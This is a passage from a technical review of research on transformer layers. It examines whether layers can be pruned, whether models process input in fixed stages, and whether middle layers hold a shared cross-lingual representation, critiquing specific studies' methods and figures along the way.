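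The theorem shows only that such models can exist. To find out how often trained models behave this way, Hinostroza and colleagues removed single layers from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo and measured the change in accuracy on ten datasets. They left out the first two and last two layers, whose importance is not disputed. A reliable cosine score would have a strong negative correlation with the change in accuracy. The correlation was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo, so the score accounted for about 21, 5 and 2 percent of the variation.

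They also ranked the 28 remaining layers by each measure and found that the cosine score gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8 percent of cases. This figure overstates the problem because it counts a layer ranked 13th instead of 12th as an error. Random rankings would be wrong 96.4 percent of the time. A more meaningful figure is 53.6 percent, the share of cases that were still wrong after they set aside the less serious errors.

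The cosine score can greatly understate a layer's importance. It suggests that layer 16 of OLMo's 32 layers does almost nothing, but removing that layer lowered accuracy by an average of 66 percent across the ten datasets, and to chance level on a set of difficult science questions.

### Choosing layers by accuracy

Hinostroza and colleagues propose scoring a layer by what the model loses without it. If $A$ is the model's accuracy, $A_{-\ell}$ its accuracy without layer $\ell$, and $r$ the accuracy of random guessing, the score is

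$$\text{relevance} = 1 - \frac{\max(A_{-\ell} - r,\ 0)}{A - r}$$

For a model that falls from 80 to 50 percent on a test with four options, this gives 1 − 25/55, or about 0.55. The score is negative if removing the layer raises accuracy.

A layer's importance, measured this way, depends heavily on the task. Removing layer 14 from OLMo lowered performance by about 41 percent on a set of mathematics problems but by only 1 percent on a set of coding problems. Removing layer 23 from Mistral improved performance on mathematics by about 25 percent and worsened it on coding by about 6 percent. The same layers had seemed unimportant for every task when measured by cosine scores.

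The new score also undermines part of the opposite claim, that reasoning tasks need all the layers. When Hinostroza and colleagues used it to remove 22 percent of Llama 3 8B's layers, the model's accuracy on HellaSwag stayed above 75 percent, compared with 78.9 percent before pruning. Gromov and colleagues had seen an immediate decline on two tests, HellaSwag and GSM8K. The improvement on GSM8K was much smaller, with little loss after two layers were removed.

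The two experiments differ in more than how well they selected layers. Hinostroza and colleagues chose layers using training questions from the same benchmark and re-tested the model after each removal, while Gromov and colleagues removed one continuous block. Some of the differences shrank when the two methods were compared more directly. Hinostroza and colleagues' procedure can also remove layers from anywhere in the network, so its success doesn't show that the deepest layers are the expendable ones.

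The data used to choose which layers to remove also matters. With a quarter of its layers removed, Llama 3 8B averaged 65.0 percent on eight benchmarks when Hinostroza and colleagues chose the layers using a mixture of questions from all eight, but 50.2 percent when they used ordinary web text. Removing layers chosen by cosine similarity gave about 60 percent whatever the data, and choosing them took about 9 minutes instead of 4.6 hours.

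Healing makes the choice of layers less important, which makes the original evidence harder to interpret. After healing, a model that had lost a random quarter of its layers was competitive with models pruned by either score. The methods separated only when more layers were removed. When Hinostroza and colleagues removed half of the layers, the healed models averaged 42 with layers chosen by accuracy, 31 by cosine similarity and 21 at random, on a scale from 0 for random guessing to 100 for perfect answers. Good results after healing therefore don't show that the removed layers contributed little, since further training can also make up for the loss of layers chosen at random.

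### What multiple-choice tests miss

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, describe a model that can still choose answers after it has lost the ability to predict text. They pruned Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B either to keep perplexity low on web text or to keep correct answers more probable than wrong ones on commonsense questions. Pruning for perplexity mostly removed neighboring layers in the middle and later parts of the network, while pruning for correct answers removed more scattered ones. The table shows results for Qwen3 8B when they scored each layer once and removed nine of its 36 layers, without healing. Accuracy is the average over six benchmarks with fixed answer options.

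| Version of Qwen3 8B | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 15.6 | 74.1 |
| Pruned to keep perplexity low | 32.4 | 54.7 |
| Pruned to keep correct answers probable | 54,071 | 53.3 |

A perplexity of 54,071 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 54,071 equally likely tokens. It could not write a sentence, but its accuracy is within two points of the other pruned model's. This is an extreme case. With a more thorough search for layers, the second goal gave a perplexity of 61 and an accuracy of 60.6. Kim and colleagues also used only one random seed, and they changed the data along with the goal, so they can't tell which change made the difference.

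Both pruned models also lost more than half of Qwen3 8B's accuracy above chance, which averages 37.5 percent on these benchmarks. Without healing, Llama 3 8B lost much more on MMLU than Llama 2 did. When Hinostroza and colleagues pruned a quarter of Llama 3 8B by cosine similarity, its score fell from 65 to 44 percent. Gromov and colleagues had suggested that models trained on more text for their size might have fewer parameters to spare. That could explain the difference, although nobody has isolated this factor.

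Retraining restores a pruned model's ability to choose answers more easily than its ability to write them. Shrestha and colleagues pruned Llama 3.1 8B by a quarter and retrained it. The model recovered about 90 percent of its original performance on multiple-choice benchmarks but only 63 percent on tasks that required it to write. They then retrained all the weights of pruned models on solutions to GSM8K problems, which should raise GSM8K scores as much as possible. Llama's score rose from 0.9 to 51.5 percent, still far below its original 79.3, and Qwen2.5 7B's rose from 2.1 to 65.2, compared with 89.4 before pruning.

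Even much more training after pruning may not restore the lost performance. Minitron, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with half the layers, was trained on about 94 billion tokens after pruning, but it scored only 23.9 percent on GSM8K when Shrestha and colleagues tested it. Its developers report stronger results after further stages of training, which the public version has not had.

### Longer reasoning

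The most demanding test so far is in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025). Reasoning models usually do better when they can write more before answering, an effect known as test-time scaling. Wang and colleagues pruned Qwen3 8B and s1.1 7B, a model based on Qwen2.5, in three ways: removing layers according to their Block Influence, removing layers from the deep end, and merging neighboring layers. They let the models write between 512 and 8,192 tokens of reasoning on difficult mathematics and science questions.

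With one layer gone, Qwen3 8B still improved as it wrote more. With two or three gone, its accuracy dropped sharply and extra tokens no longer helped much. Two layers are less than 6 percent of the model, far below the 20 to 55 percent that other models could lose before their MMLU scores collapsed. In s1.1, removing even one layer substantially weakened the effect. (The paper's introduction describes Qwen3 8B as collapsing after the loss of a single layer on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. In later experiments, versions of it with one layer missing still solved 43 to 48 percent of those problems on average.)

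The pruned models often repeated themselves. Wang and colleagues counted a solution as looping if it contained the same run of 30 tokens at least ten times. Qwen3 8B looped in 10 percent of its solutions before pruning, 40 percent after losing one layer chosen by Block Influence, and 100 percent after losing two. Fine-tuning on reasoning examples almost eliminated the loops, but the models remained well below their original accuracy, and the gap widened as they wrote more. Repetition was therefore at most part of the problem. Changing the sampling settings did not restore accuracy, and penalizing repetition lowered it further.

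Wang and colleagues also removed each layer of s1.1 in turn and found that almost every layer mattered on the 30 AIME problems. With so few problems, small differences between layers mean little, but the general result is consistent with errors accumulating over a long solution.

### How much is removable?

The claim holds in a weaker form. Models from 2023 could lose a fifth to half of their layers, mostly deep ones but not the last, and, after some retraining, still answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. The claim fails for written mathematics and long reasoning in the newer models tested, including Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

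The claim that layer 25 is removable is incomplete unless it specifies the task, how much retraining follows and which other layers are already gone. Hinostroza and colleagues found that removing one layer can make another more or less important, so a developer can't choose which layers to remove together just from knowing which are harmless to remove one at a time. A low cosine score can be used to find candidates with little compute, but it cannot replace testing the pruned model on the tasks it will be used for.

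## Do all models pass through the same stages from input to output?

Removing a middle layer harms a model much less than removing one next to the input. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) took this pattern as a clue that decoders generally work in four stages. On their account, early layers join tokens into words and names, the next layers build features of the text, later layers turn those features into a prediction, and the last few layers sharpen it. There is good evidence that the first layers differ from the rest, but it is much less clear that the middle layers form two separate stages, or that the stages come at the same relative depth in every model.

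### Dropping and swapping layers

Lad and colleagues studied 16 models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families. None of them is a chat or reasoning model. In the main experiment, they either dropped one layer or swapped two adjacent layers, running layer 4 before layer 3, for example. They then compared the altered model's next-token predictions with the original's.

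Models with one layer dropped or two layers swapped kept 72 to 95 percent of their original top predictions. This range evidently leaves out the first layer, because dropping or swapping it ruined every model's predictions. Swapping the last layer with the one before it ruined some models' predictions, but the GPT-2 models largely kept theirs. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than dropping one, so middle layers can apparently do some of their work out of order.

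Even 95 percent is less impressive than it sounds when a model has to write, because changes can accumulate over a long answer.

### Signs of the four stages

Lad and colleagues call the first stage detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) credits the idea to a 2022 study, which found neurons that respond to "Libertarian", a word the tokenizer had split into "Libert" and "arian". If early layers join such pieces, their attention should favor nearby tokens. Lad and colleagues found that it does, and that the share of attention on nearby tokens falls with depth. In layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B, they found a head that moves information from the earlier pieces of a word such as "circumnavigate" to its last piece. The head showed no such pattern on tokens that don't form a word.

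They explain the first layer's importance differently, describing the layer as an extension of the embedding table that depends only on the current token. This isn't quite right, because the first layer's attention can already read earlier tokens. Dropping the first layer still gives every later layer unfamiliar input, though, because only the first layer was trained on raw embeddings.

The evidence for the second stage, building features, combines a probe with the logit lens. The probe had to tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, as "bank" does not in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". Its accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked around the middle and then fell. Meanwhile, the logit lens showed predictions with high entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

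$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1 bit, and probabilities of 88 and 12 percent give about 0.53 bits. Lad and colleagues conclude that the middle layers contain information about meaning that the model has not yet turned into a prediction, but the probe shows only that the information can be read from those layers.

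For the third and fourth stages, they looked at single neurons in the MLPs. Multiplying the vector $w$ that a neuron adds to the residual stream by the output matrix $W_U$ gives the neuron's direct effect on the logit of every token:

$$\text{effect} = W_U\,w$$

Some neurons strongly affect the logits of a few tokens, such as words ending in "-ing", and have very little effect on the rest. Prediction neurons raise those few logits, and suppression neurons lower them. In all 16 models, prediction neurons began to appear around the midpoint and were densest at about 85 percent of the depth. Suppression neurons outnumbered them in the last layers. Logit-lens predictions approached the final prediction fastest where prediction neurons became more common.

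Model families differed greatly in how many of these neurons they had. In the best Phi models, nearly 15 percent of the neurons in a layer were prediction neurons and 25 percent were suppression neurons, five to eight times the density in GPT-2.

Lad and colleagues tested whether such neurons work together by training probes on the neurons' activations to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". In GPT-2 XL, probes on groups of prediction neurons did better than probes on single neurons and sometimes better than the model itself. The comparison with the model is unfair because the probes were trained only for this yes-or-no prediction, while the model predicts which of 50,257 tokens comes next. Lad and colleagues also didn't ablate the neurons to see whether the model's predictions depended on them.

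The main additional evidence for sharpening comes from repeating layers. When Lad and colleagues ran each layer in a block of five twice, the entropy of the final prediction fell if the block was in the second half of the network. Lower entropy only means the model is more confident, but repeating layers at 80 to 90 percent of the depth also improved benchmark scores.

The experiments did not all cover the same models:

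| Experiment | Stage it is meant to support | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping or swapping layers, effect on predictions | First and last | Four GPT-2 and four Pythia models |
| Dropping or swapping layers, effect on benchmarks | First and last | All 16 |
| Head that joins the pieces of a word | Joining tokens | Pythia 2.8B |
| Word-sense probe | Building features | All 16 |
| Entropy under the logit lens | Building features, forming a prediction | All 16 |
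| Counts of prediction and suppression neurons | Forming and sharpening a prediction | All 16 |
| Probes for "-ing" | Forming a prediction | GPT-2 XL |
| Repeating blocks of layers | Sharpening | All five families |

*Transformer Stages*, a teaching page by Kowshik and Loftus (2024), describes this work as a study of five models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters. But the work covered 16 models, and only one of them, Pythia 6.9B, is in that range.

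### Shuffling the middle layers

If a network's middle layers first build features and then form predictions, running them in the wrong order should seriously harm its performance. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) tested this on Llama 2 and BERT-Large in *Transformer Layers as Painters*. They left the first and last layers alone and either skipped a block of layers around the midpoint, reversed or shuffled their order, or ran them all in parallel on the same input. They kept Llama 2's weights fixed and fine-tuned BERT for each task, as is usual.

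Performance mostly fell gradually as the altered block grew. Shuffling the layers did less damage than reversing them, and both did less damage than skipping them. Running the layers in parallel was also better than skipping them. Replacing them all with copies of the middle one did by far the most damage, so the layers are not interchangeable.

These results cast doubt on the boundary between the second and third stages. Lad and colleagues place it around the midpoint, so reversing a large enough block runs layers that supposedly form predictions before layers that supposedly build features. If features had to be built first, the model should perform better with those layers removed than with them reversed, but Sun and colleagues found that it performed worse.

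Layer order did matter for some tasks. Scores on GSM8K's word problems and on ARC, a set of science questions, fell most steeply under most of the changes. When layers ran in parallel, scores fell gradually on the other benchmarks but sharply on GSM8K. In one example, the altered Llama 2 7B set up a shopping problem correctly but calculated 3 × 16.50 as 50.50. Median scores over several benchmarks can hide such failures, so the middle layers tolerate shuffling mainly on tasks that don't need exact intermediate results.

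Sun and colleagues found that parallel layers worked better when they fed the result back through the same layers several times. They suggest that some layers contribute only once others have prepared the input. There may be a simpler explanation. They averaged the outputs of the $M$ parallel layers, so if layer $i$ adds $F_i(h)$ to the stream, one pass gives

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} F_i(h)$$

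This adds only the average of the layers' contributions, while the normal model adds all $M$ contributions. About $M$ passes would restore the usual total, which fits the paper's finding that the best number of passes grew roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers.

Sun and colleagues divide models into a beginning, a middle and an end, based on the similarity between the vectors at different layers. In Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, the end was always a single layer, and the beginning took up a smaller share of the layers in larger models. However, the paper also states that the beginning grows in proportion to the number of layers, which contradicts this. Because the end is always one layer long, it starts at a different relative depth in a 6-layer model than in a 36-layer one. Mistral 7B tolerated changes to its layers about as well as Llama 2 7B,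 but Pythia 6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in layer order.

### Gradual refinement

The logit lens had already suggested another picture, in which each layer slightly improves a running guess and the network has no distinct stages. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* tested this picture in models with up to 20 billion parameters. The tuned lens first applies a learned matrix $A_\ell$ and vector $b_\ell$ to the activations of layer $\ell$, then decodes them as usual:

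$$\mathrm{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ so that the decoded prediction matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. With this correction, predictions tended to improve smoothly from layer to layer.

Lad and colleagues used the logit lens to judge when predictions form, so its errors matter for the four stages. In Pythia, one of the model families they studied, the tuned lens gave better predictions than the logit lens throughout the network. In BLOOM 560M and OPT 125M, the logit lens often just returned the input token in more than half of the layers. High entropy in the middle of a network can therefore mean either that the model has not yet formed a prediction or that the logit lens decodes those layers poorly. The tuned lens has the opposite weakness, since its training may lead it to extract a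 prediction that the model has not yet formed.

A second test needs no trained lens. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the model predicts the next token. To a first approximation, the layers from $i$ onward change it as follows:

$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \sum_{j=i}^{L} \left\langle F_j(h_j),\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_j)}{\partial h_j} \right\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the dot product of what layer $j$ adds and the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If the product is negative, the layer improves the prediction. In Pythia 6.9B, it was negative at least 95 percent of the time at every layer.

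This counts against a strict version of the four stages in which the first half of the network makes no progress toward a prediction. But the cosine similarity between the two vectors never exceeded 0.05 in absolute value, so at most 0.25 percent of the squared length of what a layer adds lies along the direction that reduces the loss. Layers could improve the prediction a little at every depth while also doing different jobs at different depths.

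In the tuned-lens experiments, deleting any layer of Pythia 6.9B except the first barely raised the loss, which also casts doubt on how special the last layer is. Llama 2 7B seems to differ. Sun and colleagues found it fairly robust to skipping a single layer, except for the first few and the last few.

### The stages of a single token

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applies the tuned lens to GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and describes a process of guessing and then refining. At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the top guess was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75 percent of the time, compared with about a third of the time at the output. The model eventually replaced about 80 percent of those early guesses.

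Gupta and colleagues trained another version of the lens, reducing the most common token's influence on training to a thousandth of its usual level. That token still dominated the early guesses, which suggests that the lens had not simply learned to favor common tokens.

Some correct tokens appeared at earlier layers than others. In the 32-layer Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, words like "the" first became the top guess around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. Some of this gap may arise because "the" is a good default guess and is sometimes right by luck. But depth also varied within a single answer. In Pythia 6.9B, the first, second and third tokens of three-token factual answers emerged around layers 27, 20 and 12. An average over many tokens can therefore show a boundary at a depth where few individual tokens change stage. Lad and colleagues acknowledge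 that their stages describe overall trends and that individual tokens may follow different paths.

Gupta and colleagues did find one fairly sharp transition by intervening on the model. They took the vector at the answer position of a sentiment question, whose answer is "positive" or "negative", and copied it into a run on a multiple-choice question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they did this in early layers, but past a certain depth it answered "positive" or "negative". The model evidently settles on a set of possible answers before the last layers, and the tuned lens showed the transition at about the same depth. This supports two phases for questions with fixed options, but not necessarily for ordinary text.

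### Larger and post-trained models

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest recent test, covering models from 410 million to 120 billion parameters. It proposes three stages with different boundaries: models mix information between tokens in the first 20 percent of their depth, compress it until about 85 percent, and refine it after that.

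Their main sign is a huge vector at the first token of the text. In many models, its length grows a thousandfold or more within the first few layers. Many attention heads then put most of their weight on this token, which lets them add almost nothing to the stream. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that such a vector also makes the activations look compressed. The share of the total squared length that lies along a single direction, $p_1$, must satisfy

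$$p_1 \;\ge\; \frac{\|x_0\|^2}{\sum_i \|x_i\|^2}$$

where $x_0$ is the first token's vector and the sum covers all tokens. If the first token's vector has length 1,000 and 99 others have length 10, then $p_1$ is at least 0.99, whatever the other 99 contain.

Removing what the first layer's MLP adds to that token in Llama 3 8B eliminated both the compression and the concentration of attention. This is convincing evidence that the MLP's addition causes both. But since one token can produce nearly all of the measured compression, the result provides little evidence about whether the model also compresses information about the other words.

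The two schemes also differ on attention. Lad and colleagues found that attention is most local in the early layers, whereas Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe it as spread out early and sharply local at the end. Part of the conflict comes from the measures they use. A middle-layer head that puts all its weight on the first token puts little weight on nearby tokens, but it isn't gathering wider context either. Such heads could partly explain the fall in local attention that Lad and colleagues report, but not the disagreement about the last layers.

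Several models also depart from the three-stage scheme. In some, the mixing stage lasts only one layer. Bloom 1.7B, which encodes word positions differently, returns to broad mixing near the end. Gemma 7B produces the same imbalance in vector length by shrinking the other tokens' vectors. The scheme's main signs did appear in Llama 3 70B, Qwen2 72B and OpenAI's reasoning model GPT OSS 120B, but the test used only one mathematics problem.

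There is little other evidence on post-trained models. A tuned lens trained on LLaMA 13B worked almost as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from it, as a lens trained on Vicuna itself, so ordinary chat training seems to leave the layer-by-layer predictions largely intact. It is still unclear whether long reinforcement learning does the same, and Gupta and colleagues leave reasoning models to future work.

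### What reading and writing tokens already requires

Some of the pattern is to be expected. A decoder starts with vectors that each represent one token, so it has to combine the pieces of a word before it can use the word's meaning. It also has to end with a vector that the output matrix can convert into a prediction. The outsized importance of the first layer isn't specific to language, since the tuned-lens paper notes the same effect in image classifiers with residual connections. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) likewise links gradual refinement to residual blocks, which transformers share with other networks.

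The way researchers define the signs can also make the signs appear later in the network. A neuron counts as a prediction neuron only if its vector lines up with the output matrix. The tuned-lens experiments show that the same information can take different forms at different depths, so an early neuron could favor a particular next word in a form that this test misses. This may partly explain why the test finds few prediction neurons in the first half of the network.

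However, training produces at least some of the structure in the middle layers. Kowshik and Loftus summarize work by Cheng and colleagues, who found that activations in five language models varied in the most independent ways in the middle layers. This peak was absent in untrained models and when the input was random text. In Pythia, the huge first-token vectors also appeared only after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps. But all these models were trained to predict the next token, so we can't tell from these results whether that task requires this structure or the models just happened to learn it.

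The claim that all models pass through the same stages holds in a weaker form. In the decoders tested, the first layers differ clearly from the middle ones, and the last layers usually do too. The four-stage scheme describes average trends reasonably well in 16 models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, but the boundary between its second and third stages is weak, and the stages don't occur at fixed relative depths. No one has tested the full set of four signs in larger models or in models trained to reason.

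## Are the middle layers a shared, language-neutral space and the best place to read a model?

Many researchers who want a vector that captures what a text is about take it from the middle of a model. Two claims support this choice. Middle layers are said to give better features than the last layer, and to represent meaning the same way in every language. People often present these claims together, but neither implies the other. For example, a layer could be excellent for sorting English reviews and still give their Chinese translations very different vectors.

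### Better features before the last layer

The main evidence for the first claim is *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested vectors from every layer of several models on 32 English tasks from MTEB, a standard benchmark for text embeddings (vectors that stand for whole texts). The tasks included classifying bank customers' requests, clustering scientific papers by topic and rating how similar two sentences are. The models included the decoders Pythia and Llama 3, the encoder BERT, and Mamba, a state-space model, which replaces attention with a running summary of the text.

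On nearly every task, some earlier layer did better than the last layer. The average advantage ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often near the midpoint.

The lower end of that range is weak evidence because the comparison is between the best of many layers and one fixed layer. If 24 layers were equally good and each score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score would still exceed the last layer's by about 2 points on average. Averaging over 32 tasks reduces such errors, and they can't plausibly explain a 16-point advantage. But someone who has to choose a layer before seeing the test results should expect a smaller gain than the published one.

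Skean and colleagues propose that the middle layers of decoders do well because they compress information, discarding noise while keeping what matters. They measure how widely a text's token vectors spread out using an entropy, calculated from the share of the vectors' total squared length along each of several perpendicular directions. The entropy is low when a few directions dominate. On Wikipedia text, it dropped sharply in the middle layers of Pythia 410M but stayed high throughout BERT. BERT's profile was also flatter on related measures, but its last layer was not its best on tasks either.

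This explanation is doubtful because many decoders give the first token a huge vector, which can produce a low entropy whatever the other tokens contain. One of the paper's theorems also fits the explanation poorly. Under idealized assumptions, the theorem links low entropy within texts to less variety between texts, which should make texts harder to tell apart. But Pythia often did best around its middle layers, where its entropy was low.

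A simpler explanation, which Skean and colleagues also mention, is that the last layers specialize in the training objective. In a decoder, that objective is predicting the next token, and "the" may be the right prediction after both a recipe and a contract.

Mamba's last layer was not its best either, so the pattern doesn't require attention. It is less clear how much Mamba compresses its middle layers. The paper's discussion describes Mamba's curves as flatter and more uniform than Pythia's, but one figure caption groups Mamba with Pythia as showing pronounced changes.

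### Where the best layer is somewhere else

The last layer is sometimes the best one to read. Skean and colleagues also tested five image models on classifying photographs, and in four of them (ViT, BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE) accuracy rose up to the last layer. Accuracy peaked in the intermediate layers only in AIM, which learns to predict the next patch of an image much as a decoder predicts the next token.

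Skean and colleagues conclude that this kind of next-step training produces the peak in the middle. But only one of the five image models was trained this way, so other differences between the models could be the cause. The conclusion also doesn't explain why BERT does better before its last layer and BEiT does not, even though both learn to fill in hidden parts of their input (words for BERT, image patches for BEiT).

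In language models, the best layer to read depends on the property and the model. Bogdan's classifiers worked best at earlier layers for simple properties of objects than for analogies. Paraphrase similarity peaked much earlier in Gemma 3 12B than in DeepSeek-V3, and a conversation partner's expertise was easiest to read from a model's early layers. An average over the 32 MTEB tasks hides such differences, and those tasks mostly concern what a text is about, which may favor the middle layers.

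Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, argue for choosing a small set of layers that complement each other rather than a single best layer. Their method first fits a simple linear model that predicts the labels from each layer's vectors, and picks the layer with the best score. It then removes from the remaining layers whatever the chosen layer already contains, picks the one that best predicts the remaining error, and repeats this step. They report that such sets do better than the standard ways of using layers, for text and other kinds of data, and that the advantage grows with the model's depth.

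In an example with a car-classifying image model, the vectors in the chosen layers spread unusually evenly over many directions. Batra and colleagues present this as a sign of good geometry, but their selection score explicitly rewards an even spread, so the method would tend to choose such layers even if the spread did not affect accuracy.

The claim that the middle layers give the best features holds in a weaker form. For general text classification and comparison, the last layer of a decoder is usually a poor default, and the midpoint is a sensible place to start. For a specific property, it takes little compute to test every layer on one set of examples and confirm the best layer on another.

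### An English space or a neutral one?

The claim about a shared space comes largely from *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) by Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues. They applied the logit lens to Llama 2, a family of decoders trained mostly on English. In one prompt, the model had to translate the French word "fleur" into Chinese. The lens showed the English word "flower" in the middle layers, and the Chinese word replaced it only near the end.

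Wendler and colleagues proposed that the middle layers of Llama 2 represent concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. They offered this as an alternative to the simpler interpretation that the model translates everything into English first.

The logit lens can't easily show which description is right, because its output is always a token. If the middle layers contained a completely language-neutral vector for the idea of a flower, the lens would show whichever word for it has the most similar output vector. In a model trained mostly on English, that word would probably be "flower".

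Other studies disagree on whether the shared space is language-neutral. *Positional Cognitive Specialization* (Salim, Ku and Pao, 2026) reports that Zhao and colleagues found that middle layers process mostly English tokens, while the layers at both ends process mostly other languages. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* instead argues for a core that belongs to no language. It distinguishes shared neurons, which are consistently active in several languages, from exclusive neurons, which are active in only one. As models developed, the shared neurons became more numerous and more important, while the exclusive ones became less important.

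This is good evidence that languages increasingly share parts of a model, but a neuron can be active in eight languages and still represent a concept in a way that suits English best. The same ambiguity affects work beyond text, where a common form may still favor one language or type of data. MIT's *Like human brains, large language models reason about diverse data* reports that Wu and colleagues found early layers specific to a language or type of data, followed by internal layers that represent different types in a common form.

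### Newer models and eight languages

If the shared space only reflected the dominance of English in Llama 2's training data, models trained on more Chinese might lack it. The independent researcher David Noel Ng (2026), in *Do LLMs Break the Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis?*, tested four recent models. Qwen3.5 27B, MiniMax M2.5 and GLM-4.7 come from Chinese companies, whose training data probably contain much more Chinese than Llama 2's. The fourth was OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. All but Qwen3.5 are mixture-of-experts models. (The title refers to the hypothesis that the language people speak shapes how they think.)

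Ng wrote one sentence on each of eight topics, such as photosynthesis, soup and contract law, and used versions of each in English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Russian and Hindi. At every layer, he measured the cosine similarity of all 2,016 pairs of the 64 sentences. If a layer organizes texts by meaning, the Hindi sentence about photosynthesis should be more similar to its Japanese version than to the Hindi sentence about soup.

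Raw similarities are hard to interpret because vectors at the same layer tend to point in similar directions. In an earlier test with four sentences, the similarity between all pairs approached 1 by about layer 5, even between a fact and an unrelated line of poetry in another language. Ng therefore subtracted the average vector $\bar h$ at each layer before comparing sentences $i$ and $j$:

$$\text{centered similarity} = \cos(h_i - \bar h,\; h_j - \bar h)$$

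In Qwen3.5 27B, which has 64 layers, sentences in the same language were more alike than translations in about the first five layers. Translations were more alike from about layer 10 to layer 45, and language became important again after that. The other three models showed the same order. When Ng projected the vectors onto their two main directions of variation, the 64 points grouped by language at both ends of the network and by topic in the middle.

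Ng's averages over the whole of Qwen3.5 give a less tidy picture:

| Pair of sentences | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same topic, different languages | 0.902 |
| Same language, different topics | 0.891 |
| Different topics and languages | 0.829 |

Sharing a topic raises the similarity by 0.073 on average, and sharing a language raises it by 0.062. These averages include the early and late layers, where language is supposed to matter, so they don't contradict the curves. Testing Ng's statement that thought and language are "cleanly separated" in the middle layers would require averages for those layers alone.

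Ng describes the averages as centered, but they are almost certainly raw. Centered vectors add up to zero. If 64 of them have equal length, the average cosine similarity over all pairs must be

$$-\frac{1}{63} \approx -0.016$$

Unequal lengths can change this value, but an average above 0.8 would require an extreme imbalance.

The experiment also cannot show whether the shared space is language-neutral or English. If the middle layers moved every sentence toward its English version, the Hindi and Japanese versions would also become more similar to each other. One could check whether the English version is closest to the center of each group of translations, but not from Ng's averages, which combine all pairs of languages.

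This is a useful replication because it tests a range of models and supports a shared representation in some that are much larger and newer than Llama 2. However, it covers only eight meanings, with one sentence per meaning in each language.

The region's relative depth also varies between models. Ng estimates that all four models need about 15 layers to turn the shared representation back into a particular language. That would be 42 percent of GPT-OSS's 36 layers but 16 percent of GLM-4.7's 92. The estimate is rough, since Ng put the start of this last phase in Qwen3.5 at about layer 55 in one analysis and about layer 45 in the other.

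### Teaching Llama 2 a new language

If the middle layers already handle meaning in a shared form, a model should be able to learn a new language by changing mostly the layers before and after them. Salim and colleagues tested this by training Llama 2 7B on 52,000 instructions machine-translated into Javanese or Sundanese. In each run, they trained only some of the model's 32 layers. They started with two layers at the input or output end and added two more at a time.

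They then had the model translate single words from Javanese, which requires understanding the new language, and into Javanese, which requires producing it. When the model translated from Javanese, training the front layers quickly brought it close to the level of full training, while training the rear layers hardly helped until the trained part reached the front of the network. When it translated into Javanese, training ten rear layers was enough for high accuracy, but training ten front layers brought no improvement. Results in Sundanese followed the same pattern.

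Salim and colleagues also varied which eight layers they trained, moving from the four outermost at each end toward the middle. Word translation was nearly as good as after full training when they trained the outermost eight, but about as bad as with no training when they trained the central eight. Training the outermost quarter of the layers kept scores on other tasks within 2 to 3 percent of those after full training.

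The runs on front layers also trained the embedding table, and the runs on rear layers also trained the output matrix. These two components deal directly with words, so part of the contrast may come from them. They can't explain all of it, because performance also improved as Salim and colleagues added layers.

*Positional Cognitive Specialization* compares the two ends of the model to the areas of the human brain for understanding and producing speech. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it identifies where changes help the model learn a language and doesn't show which layers understand or produce a language the model already knows well.

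The results are equally consistent with middle layers that are shared between languages and with middle layers that work in English. In the second case, the model could learn to convert Javanese into English near the input and back near the output. Two related languages in one model, both written here in the Latin alphabet, are also too few to show how a model would learn a language with a very different grammar or script.

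In the models tested, the middle layers therefore share a representation across languages, if sharing is judged by which sentences have similar vectors. Whether that representation is language-neutral remains untested in the newer models, because a neutral space and a non-neutral one would both produce the results so far.

### Running the middle layers twice

Ng takes the shared space as evidence that the middle layers reason, and supports this with a different experiment. In 2024, he copied a block of seven middle layers in a fine-tuned version of Qwen2 72B, so that the model ran the block twice in a row. He changed no weights. The resulting model took first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face.

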